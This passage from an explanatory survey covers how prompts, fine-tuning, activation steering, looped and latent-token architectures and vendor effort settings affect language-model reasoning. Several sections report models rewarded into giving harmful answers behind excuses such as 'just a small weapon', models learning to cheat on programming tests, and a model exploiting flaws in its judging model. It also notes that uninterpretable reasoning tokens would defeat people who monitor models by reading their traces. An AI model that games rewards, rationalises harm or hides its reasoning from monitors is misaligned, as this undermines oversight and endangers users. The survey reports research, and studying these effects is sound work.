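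After training on 238 examples, overall compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for the capitals rule but reached only 9% for the JSON rule, and the model became worse at following word limits. Training on the remaining 715 examples as well raised overall compliance to 44% and reduced accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since the training questions came from a different source.

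These figures measure how well the model learned rules it had practised. In experiments published in April 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian tested whether the effect would extend to other rules. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four models on 240 examples with ReasonIF's instructions, then tested them on CoTControl, which also pairs problems with instructions about the reasoning. Average compliance on CoTControl rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

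The instruction to write in capitals appears in both sets. Excluding it lowers the average gain from 5.9 points to 5.0, so most of the improvement did not come from practice on the same rule. The gains were largest for instructions to use upper or lower case, avoid certain words, and include given sentences. They were larger in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen models.

Following the rule sometimes displaced reasoning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-120B considered an instruction to put "meow" between the words of its trace but never started doing so. After fine-tuning, it followed the instruction but wrote no coherent reasoning.

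Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that so few examples probably brought out an ability the models already had. The prefilling experiments by Van Deventer and colleagues support this, since a few words at the start of a trace could produce high compliance without training. Unlike prefilling, fine-tuning does not require access to the trace, but more than 90% of the traces on CoTControl still broke the rule.

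### Moving rules from the prompt into the weights

A developer who wants a model to consider certain rules can include them in every prompt, or train the model to recall them. OpenAI used the second approach for its o1 model. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company turned a prompt into training data:

1. For each conversation, OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message.
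2. A reasoning model wrote a trace that referred to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. OpenAI filtered the outputs, removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained.
4. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from a second model that could see the rules.

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's effects so that the prompt can be dropped is known as prompt distillation or context distillation. In the notation of the formula, the aim is

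p_new(z, y | x) ≈ p_old(z, y | x, s)

The new model should write, from the question x alone, the same steps z and answer y that the old model wrote from x and the instruction s. Filtering can make the new model better than the prompted old model because it removes outputs in which the prompt failed.

In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple code to ask how to take website payments that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies the rule against helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse, even though the prompt doesn't contain that rule.

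OpenAI reports that o1 refused more malicious requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless ones. These were different models with different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the rules from the prompt into training. A direct test would give the same model the rules in its prompt.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, explain why developers might not want to rely on the prompt. A full set of rules makes every input long, which slows the model down, and the model may overlook the rule that applies. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that rules in a system prompt defended well against harmful requests when the input was short, but as the input grew longer, the model did worse than with no rules. Interventions that acted at every token kept working on longer inputs.

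Training did not make the rules fully dependable either. Pathmanathan and Huang used traces from seven reasoning models to train six smaller ones. When a trained model gave an unsafe response, it often answered safely in most other attempts at the same request. Its internal state was also closer to its state before training after an unsafe response than after a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses and chose the one furthest from that earlier state, which reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. The source of the traces also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter model lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

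One clear advantage of keeping rules in a prompt is that people can read, change and check them without retraining the model, as *MAC* (2026) points out. A developer who finds a bad rule in a prompt can delete it, but removing a rule that was trained into the weights requires training again and testing whether it is gone.

### How much a better prompt can recover

The case for prompts is stronger than these comparisons suggest, because a poor prompt can make an untrained model look worse than it is. Reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that formatting accounted for most of the gain from short training, and that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. When Chen and colleagues accepted an answer in the marked form anywhere in the response, the original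 model's scores rose on every benchmark. The study of training on one example cites work in which base models did significantly better without the usual prompt template.

As in the accuracy experiments, the measured gain from training depends on the prompt used for comparison. A fair test should compare the trained model with the original model, using the best prompt that can be found for the original.

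Software can search for that prompt. The best-known example is GEPA, a 2025 method whose developers reported that improving a prompt could match or beat reinforcement learning. In *MAC*, a language model examines the errors the current prompt leads to and decides whether to add, change or remove a rule. Other models then write the new version, and the process repeats.

Such a search can plausibly beat reinforcement learning when a model has the necessary skills but lacks information about the task. If answers fail because they omit a required unit, one sentence in the prompt can fix all of them, while with reinforcement learning the model has to learn the same habit from many scored attempts. But according to *MAC*, automatic methods typically need many labelled examples, produce prompts that are hard to interpret, and give diminishing returns. The theorem by Yu and colleagues also applies,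 since a prompt chosen from many candidates may suit only the examples used to choose it.

Even if a prompt outperformed a short run of reinforcement learning, that would not show that a prompt could replace a long run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from millions of outputs, and no general instruction in the earlier experiments produced a comparable result on AIME problems. There may be an alternative to both prompting and training, however. Bangera and Gupta report that Karan and Du matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning without any training, by repeatedly sampling from the base model and favouring text to which it assigned high probability.

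### How long trained behaviour lasts

The effects of training last beyond a single conversation, but developers often train a model again, and later rewards can counteract earlier ones. DeepSeek found this when it rewarded a model for responses that another model judged helpful. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the judging model. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training.

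Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested durability more severely. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to game a test. Two others were arbitrary preferences, for American companies and for six kinds of cheese, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The training combined documents about the rules, context distillation and reinforcement learning. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses when the prompt didn't mention the rules.

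The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request took the form of a mathematics problem. After 60 steps, the original GPT-OSS-20B gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models trained on the rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the rules on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The earlier training mostly delayed the change, and the delay did not depend on the particular rule, because it was about as long in models trained without the rule against harm.

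The rules continued to affect the reasoning even when they no longer prevented harmful answers. In the models that had learned the rules, 92% of harmful answers came after an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". For the original model after the same training, the figure was 34%.

Some effects of the training lasted in a second experiment, in which the researchers rewarded models for passing programming tests by cheating. Models trained on the rules learned to cheat at programming, but they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, which were unlike the new training. Khursheed and colleagues also cite other studies with mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on documents about a set of rules survived later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, while Baines and colleagues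 found that a small share of conflicting examples could erase the effects of similar training. Later training seems to weaken these effects most when it rewards the opposite behaviour, as Khursheed and colleagues deliberately did.

The researchers also tried to reduce harmful answers with a prompt. In one test they put the full set of rules back at the start of the conversation, and in another they began the model's reasoning with a reminder of the rules. Neither brought harmful answers close to their earlier level.

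## Experiments that change reasoning inside the network

Researchers can also change how a model reasons without retraining it, by altering its internal state while it runs. Adding a vector at a single token can produce much the same written steps as the step-by-step instruction, which helps explain the instruction's effect. Other researchers have built networks that do part of their reasoning without words, which leaves less for a prompt to act on.

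### Finding a direction linked to reasoning

For each token, every layer of a transformer produces a vector, usually of thousands of numbers. Activation steering adds another vector to it:

new state = old state + α · v

Here v is the direction of the change and α is its strength. The simplest way to find v is to run the same questions with and without the step-by-step instruction, average the internal states in each condition, and subtract one average from the other. But the result also reflects any other differences between the two conditions, such as the layout of the prompt.

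A sparse autoencoder can separate some of these influences. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's internal state from a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher can strengthen one without changing the others.

### Setting off the steps without the instruction

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (January 2026) used such features to make models reason when the prompt told them not to. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for the answer "directly without explanations". They looked for the features whose strength at the first generated token differed most between the prompts, then steered each one separately and kept those that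 helped.

In the main test, they used the direct prompt and steered one layer, only while the model generated its first token. One feature was enough for the two Llama models, while the Qwen models needed five and the Gemma models ten. The strength α, measured in multiples of a feature's average size, ranged from 15 to 70. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

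| Model | α | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
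| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering produced most of the instruction's gain, usually with far fewer tokens. Steering random features from the same layer of Llama 8B gave only 26.1% on average, so the effect depended on the choice of feature. The simpler method of subtracting averages worked nearly as well in Llama 8B (68.4%) but hardly at all in Qwen3-4B (34.6%).

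The gains were smaller on a logic task about the order of three objects. Steering raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6%, and the step-by-step prompt raised it to 77.2%. Neither method helped much on GPQA. A limit on output length is a more likely cause than the one He and colleagues give, which is that the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, and its accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A cutoff at about 512 tokens would explain both the uniform length and the low accuracy. It may also have lowered the Qwen models' step-by-step scores on GSM8K, making steering look closer in accuracy to the step-by-step prompt than it was. When He and colleagues tested a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model whose GPQA responses averaged over 3,500 tokens, steering raised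 accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, and the step-by-step prompt raised it to 42.9%.

It is less clear that the instruction itself works through these features. In Llama 8B, the feature's peak strength early in the response averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of prompt explained only about 2% of the variation, and the feature was probably inactive in most step-by-step responses. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it followed the step-by-step prompt, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though it wrote as much as before. But suppressing 25 features at every token could damage a model in many ways, and they report no comparison with 25 random features.

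Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give further reason for caution about what such features represent. They selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model write ordinary text that would activate them and reword reasoning so that it would not. None passed, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

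Ma and colleagues also steered three features in Gemma 3 12B. One left the model's AIME accuracy unchanged and two lowered it, while GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Unlike He and colleagues, they had not first checked which features improved answers, which may explain the different results. A feature that represents only a phrase could still trigger reasoning if that phrase usually comes before a worked solution.

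### How much the first word explains

Steering at the first token changed Llama 8B's most probable openings from a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 to the word "Let". Much of the effect may therefore resemble that of prefilling, although the altered internal state can also affect later tokens.

An earlier experiment showed that the first words of a response can affect whether a model answers correctly. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models a question with no instruction and generated a full answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens. One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The most probable opening led PaLM 2 to answer 60 dollars immediately. The tenth began "We can calculate" and led to the correct answer, 64 dollars.

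To choose among the ten, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between each answer token and the runner-up. The gap was 0.029 for the wrong answer and 0.994 for the right one. Choosing by this measure and pooling similar answers raised the largest PaLM 2 model's GSM8K accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 67.8%. The original model could therefore already produce written solutions, but its top choice of token usually led it to skip them.

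In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in vectors trained by reinforcement learning. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights and trained only a vector added at one layer. At the last layer, the vector closed more than half the gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. It mainly made "To" more probable as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent word was "Step" and the vector's effect was weaker. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently and often did better.

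Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning on harder problems a model can get from changing only how its solutions begin. Their trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base began every solution with "Alright", so they made the original model begin the same way. In another test, they ran both models together and used the trained model's token wherever the models' top choices for the next token differed. The table shows average accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

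| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the original model's own first choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the two differ, about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening accounted for about a third of the gain, and most of the rest came from a small number of later choices. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit as those choices. An instruction may be able to produce a good opening, but to match the trained model it would also have to influence many later decisions.

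*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes another method that needs no instruction. It samples texts after raising the probability of each to a power. With a power of 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method matched reinforcement learning in the original experiments. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. It also made long outputs more likely to end in repetition. A model's most probable solutions are evidently not always the ones that training would favour.

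### Steering base models towards the habits of reasoning models

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences, and they more often expressed uncertainty or backtracked, meaning they gave up one approach and tried another.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether steering could produce such habits in base models. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds and trained a steering vector for each kind in the corresponding base model. Then they ran the two models together. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add, and the base model generated the token.

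For four reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, this method closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on mathematics while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, rose from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500, compared with 95.8% for its trained version. Vectors in random directions made accuracy worse than no steering, and choosing the kind of sentence at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. A handful of vectors cannot store the answers to thousands of problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the mathematics. But the reasoning model determined when to use each vector, so the method cannot work without it.

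Steering closed only about 11% of the gap for five models whose training had included imitating reasoning traces, four of them by imitation alone. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use habits it already has, while imitation can teach new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have been worse at capturing what imitation taught.

Two other studies support this distinction. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one fixed vector per layer to reproduce the behaviour of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors kept over 85% of the gain on most of their tasks, but worked much less well when imitating models that had learned in other ways. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors alone matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics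 benchmarks. Part of the gain in such comparisons may come from better formatting or from a poor starting prompt. Sinii and colleagues' ten-point gain from the word "To" suggests that their original model was performing far below its best.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They ran the trained model's own traces through the original Llama, recorded its internal state, and calculated a direction from the points shortly before the text changed course. Adding this direction made the trained model backtrack more, but had no such effect on the original. The original model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but had not learned to use it to backtrack.

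### The instruction as one of several triggers

Together, these experiments suggest that "Let's think step by step" is one of several ways to get a model to write out steps, which its weights already support. Other wordings, a suitable first word, a different choice of token or a steered feature can do the same. This fits Genewein and colleagues' account of prompts as evidence.

The case is strongest for whether a model writes steps at all. It would be weaker if the instruction still worked after researchers had suppressed only the internal feature. It would also be weaker if steering helped no more than prefilling the word that steering makes most probable, since the feature would then add nothing to the explanation. A further test would use a model that had never learned from worked solutions. If an instruction or a steering vector still made it reason well, the ability could not have come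 from imitating such solutions.

The AIME results and the failure to steer the original Llama into backtracking both suggest that the quality of the steps depends on abilities that reasoning models have learned and that no single trigger can switch on. The term "reasoning mode" is therefore useful for describing how a response begins, but it does not capture everything that makes the response succeed.

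Steering also requires access to the network's internal state, which companies do not offer to users of closed models such as ChatGPT. A vector that helps on one task or model can hurt performance on another. In He and colleagues' tests, steering lowered Gemma 3 4B's GPQA accuracy from 30.8% to 21.7%, although length limits may have contributed. Vectors that Sinii and colleagues had trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of the general instruction-following model of the same size. A bad prompt can do similar harm, but anyone can read its instructions.

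### Replacing words with vectors or reserved tokens

A steered model still reasons in words, while latent reasoning models such as COCONUT (2024) learn to replace some of the words with internal vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) notes that such methods have produced shorter reasoning but less accurate answers than written chains of thought.

Their own method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, published in April 2026, uses tokens instead of vectors. They add 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, with no meaning at first, and let the model write up to 128 of them before its answer. The training has three parts:

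1. The model sees a question, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. While predicting the answer, it can attend to the question and the new tokens but not to the written solution, so any useful information from the solution has to pass through the new tokens.
2. The written solution disappears, and the model learns to produce the new tokens from the question alone. The researchers alternate these two parts three times.
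3. Reinforcement learning rewards strings of tokens that lead to good answers.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with this method and used 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. Reinforcement learning without the first two parts gave 82.0%, about the same as the untrained model. Shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. This is good evidence that the answer depended on their order and that they did more than give the network extra room to compute.

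The method has not replaced written reasoning on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, the model scored 24.4% using an average of 3,438 tokens, while reasoning in words scored 25.6% using 9,343. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens could be the new kind, so the model must have written thousands of ordinary tokens in its answers. The untrained model scored 23.3%, so the test shows little about the benefit of either kind of training.

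These designs limit what a prompt can control. A user can still ask the model to solve a problem with algebra, and the request may influence the new tokens, but nobody can check whether a string such as "C AE F A" is algebra. Ramji and colleagues suggest that researchers could study how the model uses each token, since the tokens are visible and countable. For now, people who monitor models by reading their reasoning would lose most of the information they rely on.

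### Repeating layers

Looped models, which apply the same layers several times before producing each token, can still write a chain of thought.

*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes how to convert an existing model so that a developer can choose the number of passes through its shared layers for each run. Training continues on ordinary text, with a random number of passes at each step, so that the layers learn to work at many depths. Every pass also receives the original input, which keeps it available as the internal state changes. The Ouro models, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), instead learned during training how much depth to use. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched other models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks.

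Such comparisons mix the effect of looping with differences in training data. *Closing the Loop* (October 2026) removed this problem by training looped and ordinary models on the same data. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary one of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, by 14 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH, but it also did more computation per token. When compared with an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters that matched its computation per token, it came close on reasoning and reading comprehension but did not overtake it, so looping saved memory more than it improved reasoning. The looped model also took 1.4 times as many resources to train as the larger model.

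*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for looped models that use only some of their weights for each token. These models consistently outperformed ordinary ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. The benefit of looping therefore depends on the model's design, and in some designs it may justify the extra computation.

Developers can also combine looping with reinforcement learning. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) rewarded the intermediate passes of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model as well as its final output. The model scored 26.7% (eight problems) on the 2026 AIME, compared with 3.3% (one problem) for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after ordinary reinforcement learning. The Ouro model used more computation per token and had a different training history, so the gap does not measure the benefit of looping alone.

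A looped model with a fixed number of passes does the extra computation regardless of the prompt, so looping is a more dependable way to add computation than an instruction to think harder. However, the number of passes does not determine what the model computes, and the intermediate passes are harder to inspect than written steps.

### Controlling the steps with outside code

A program outside the model can control the order of reasoning without changing the network. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and includes the result in the next prompt. For the fruit problem, the first call could request the price of an apple, the second the cost of six apples at 3 dollars each, and the third how much of the 30 dollars remains. The model cannot skip the second step or do the third one first, because the program controls which question it receives.

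The program doesn't control how the model reasons within each call. If the model wrongly outputs that an apple costs 4 dollars, later steps will use that price. The program also needs a plan. If the model writes it, the order of calls is still fixed, but the plan may be wrong.

Code is most useful when it can check each result. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, a program could keep track of the disks and ask the model for one move at a time. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 moves in about 36% of attempts. If the program caught nine out of ten wrong moves and asked again, the success rate would rise to about 90%. However, a program that could recognise every wrong move in this puzzle could also solve it without the model.

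Unlike steering or a new architecture, this method works with closed models and leaves readable text at every step. It requires more calls to the model, takes longer, and needs a program that suits the task. It is poorly suited to questions whose next step depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

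## Evidence from deployed models and long conversations

Most people use language models through a company's app or programming interface, where they can write prompts and change the settings the company offers, but can't retrain the network or add vectors to it. In late 2026, those settings do much of what the prompt "Let's think step by step" once did, although some of them are prompts themselves.

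### Effort levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users set how much a model reasons by choosing from a short list of levels. OpenAI calls this setting reasoning effort, and it can range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels for the Claude models, from "low" to "max". Google's *Gemini thinking* lists up to four levels for the Gemini models, from "minimal" to "high".

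The amount of reasoning at a given level varies, because all three companies' models also adjust to the question and reason less about simple requests. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance and warns that no level guarantees a reasoning trace for every request. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest to reasoning every time. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, it reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above.

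Levels have largely replaced token budgets. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of 128 to 32,768 reasoning tokens, but Google warns that the model may go over or under it. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject such budgets. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that automatic adjustment reliably outperformed the older mode in its internal evaluations.

Users can still set a hard limit on the whole output, including the reasoning. Google says its servers enforce this limit without changing how much reasoning the model attempts. The model may therefore stop partway through its reasoning and return an empty answer, and the user still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends that users who are starting out leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

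### Models that always reason

The table shows which models let users turn reasoning off. Its sources are OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking*, two Google lists of Gemini levels, and the tests by Ariel and colleagues.

| Model | Can users turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No such level; the lowest is "low" |
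| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Not fully; "minimal" comes close for most requests |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before a response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Qwen4-Max | Yes |

Some open-weight models work the same way. Tinfoil, a company that hosts such models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as models that always reason.

Turning the reasoning mode off may only move the reasoning steps into the answer. Google's *Thinking* warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash can still write text that resembles reasoning in its answer when its thinking budget is zero. Qwen4-Max often did the same in the MATH-500 tests. Users can also think a model has stopped reasoning when its reasoning is only hidden. One fix suggested in *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, is to delete the reasoning from the output before showing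 it to users, which leaves the computation, cost and delay unchanged.

### Settings that are part of the prompt

An effort level works partly as a prompt, at least in Claude. According to Anthropic, the service writes the chosen level into the text the model receives.

One of Anthropic's examples shows a side effect of this. The service stores its processing of the beginning of a conversation and reuses it as long as that beginning stays the same. In the example, a program sends three questions about a passage from a novel. The service stores 3,546 tokens on the first request and reuses all of them on the second, which has the same effort level. On the third, the effort level is lower and the service reuses none, as one would expect if the level comes before the passage in the input.

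In the formula, choosing a level changes s but not the weights, just as a typed instruction does. The word "low" doesn't explain how to reason less, so its effect presumably comes from training, as in L1, where reinforcement learning trained the model to follow the instruction "Think for N tokens".

Some open-weight models have reasoning controls that can be set in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models take their reasoning level from the system prompt (also called the system message). Their message format defines only low, medium and high, and the hosting company Tinfoil rejects any other value. Qwen3 users can turn reasoning on or off by typing "/think" or "/no_think" in a message. In an example from *Reasoning effort*, a guide by the hosting company Doubleword, a user asks for 17 × 19 and ends the message with "/no_think". The model then skips its reasoning, though the output may still contain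 an empty reasoning block. Qwen's developers trained the model to treat these strings as switches, and a model without that training would probably not respond to them this way.

Anthropic also suggests steering single messages by adding a sentence, such as "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. But the second sentence doesn't reliably reduce reasoning in Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. For these models, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level instead. It warns that exact wording can matter and advises developers to compare results with and without the added sentence.

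The effort level and the sentence both reach Claude as text, but the level controls reasoning more reliably. The most likely reason is that training tied the level, but not the sentence, to an amount of reasoning. This would match the number-game experiment by Marjanović and colleagues, in which a model learned to keep to a token budget only when the reward depended on it. But comparing the level with the sentence is a much less controlled test than that experiment. Outsiders don't know which sentences Anthropic used in training, or whether the level also changes something besides the prompt. At medium effort, the sentence also contradicts the level, so Fable 5.2 may be giving the level priority when the two conflict.

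Written instructions have practical advantages. They work in any app that accepts text, they can apply to a single message, and adding one at the end of a conversation leaves the stored processing of the earlier text intact.

### What developers advise about prompts

Anthropic's advice has changed a great deal since 2024, when its *Let Claude think* recommended adding "Think step by step" as the simplest way to get written reasoning. In its example, Claude identified the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* before answering whether they came from the same country.

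By 2025, Claude had a built-in reasoning mode, and Anthropic's *extended thinking tips* warned against prescribing the steps. Its example of what to avoid was a mathematics prompt that told Claude to identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x. Anthropic suggested asking Claude to think about the problem thoroughly, consider several approaches and try another method if the first one failed. It recommended more detailed steps only if the general request didn't work well.

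In its current guide, Anthropic keeps that order of preference and treats a request for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when the reasoning mode is off. OpenAI advises users to state the goal, the constraints and the form of the output "without prescribing every intermediate step". Neither company objects to steps that belong to the task. Anthropic, for example, still recommends a numbered list when the order or completeness of the steps matters.

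The companies disagree about worked examples. Anthropic says examples in the prompt shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its reasoning trace. DeepSeek, according to Ariel and colleagues' survey of published claims, found that examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 worse and recommended leaving them out. Anthropic's advice also differs between its own models. It recommends asking most Claude models to check their answers before finishing, but advises against this for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may overdo it when told to.

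These guides are good evidence of what developers built and what they expect to work, but not of how well it works, because the companies rarely publish the tests behind their advice. The history of the guides doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction either, since the models, their training and their settings all changed between 2024 and 2026. The advice in the guides is consistent with the controlled experiments, where both the step-by-step instruction and prescribed methods usually added little to the accuracy of models that already wrote out steps.

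### What outsiders can't test

Researchers can't easily check the advice on the leading models because the companies hide the reasoning traces. Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's raw trace, written by a different model. On its newer models, it leaves out even the summary unless the user requests it. Google provides summaries of Gemini's reasoning, along with an encrypted record that software can send back in later turns.

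Outsiders can still test whether a prompt controls the length of these models' reasoning, because the companies report how many reasoning tokens each request used. They could repeat the experiments in which the prompt requested a token budget. Repeating ReasonIF is much harder, because a summary in ordinary sentences doesn't show whether the trace was in capitals or avoided commas. The summary may also leave out the step that would reveal the model's method.

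From Claude 4.6 onwards, Anthropic's models also no longer let users prefill the response, which rules out the forced baseline that Ariel and colleagues used. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. Anthropic says it returns summaries of the reasoning to prevent misuse, but this leaves the public dependent on the company's own tests for claims about how prompts affect the trace.

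### Instructions in a long conversation

The software normally sends an effort level with every request, so the setting stays in effect. OpenAI also lets developers change the level partway through a conversation, and the new level applies until they change it again. An instruction in the first message also stays in the input, but more text accumulates after it as the conversation continues.

Anthropic reports that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. This could mean that earlier instructions lose influence, but later messages may simply need less reasoning, as when someone asks for a plan and then for small corrections to it.

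One proposed cause of instructions weakening is that each token gets less attention on average as a conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would get 5% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 0.25% in a 20,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and they can learn to keep attending to an important instruction, so this calculation shows why an instruction might weaken but not by how much.

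In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma 4 31B in the system message to answer only in English. They then added ordinary exchanges between a user and the model before the user asked for a response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one added exchange and never after eight.

Even in the longer conversations, Gemma almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the user's request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether a response broke one. So simple dilution can't have made the instruction unreadable. Attention may still be part of the explanation, since a direct question about conflicts could make the model attend to the instruction again.

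The inserted exchanges may also have had an effect apart from their length. In each one, the model did what the user asked. Genewein and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about what comes next, and on their account, eight such exchanges are evidence that the model will do what the user asks the next time too. Researchers could separate this effect from that of length by inserting one long exchange with as many tokens as the eight short ones. If compliance fell just as far, length would be the more likely cause.

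The result also concerns an instruction that a later request contradicts, so it doesn't show that "think step by step" would fade over eight exchanges if nobody asked for anything different. Llama also broke its word limit in the *Drift No More?* example as conflicting requests accumulated.

### Where models fail when instructions conflict

Developers want models to follow an order of authority when instructions conflict. In the order that Kariyappa and Suh use, the system message comes first, followed by the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, and text from tools such as a search engine or an email inbox. To follow this order, a model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one takes priority, and write a response that follows that decision. The researchers used reasoning traces to find the first step where a model failed.

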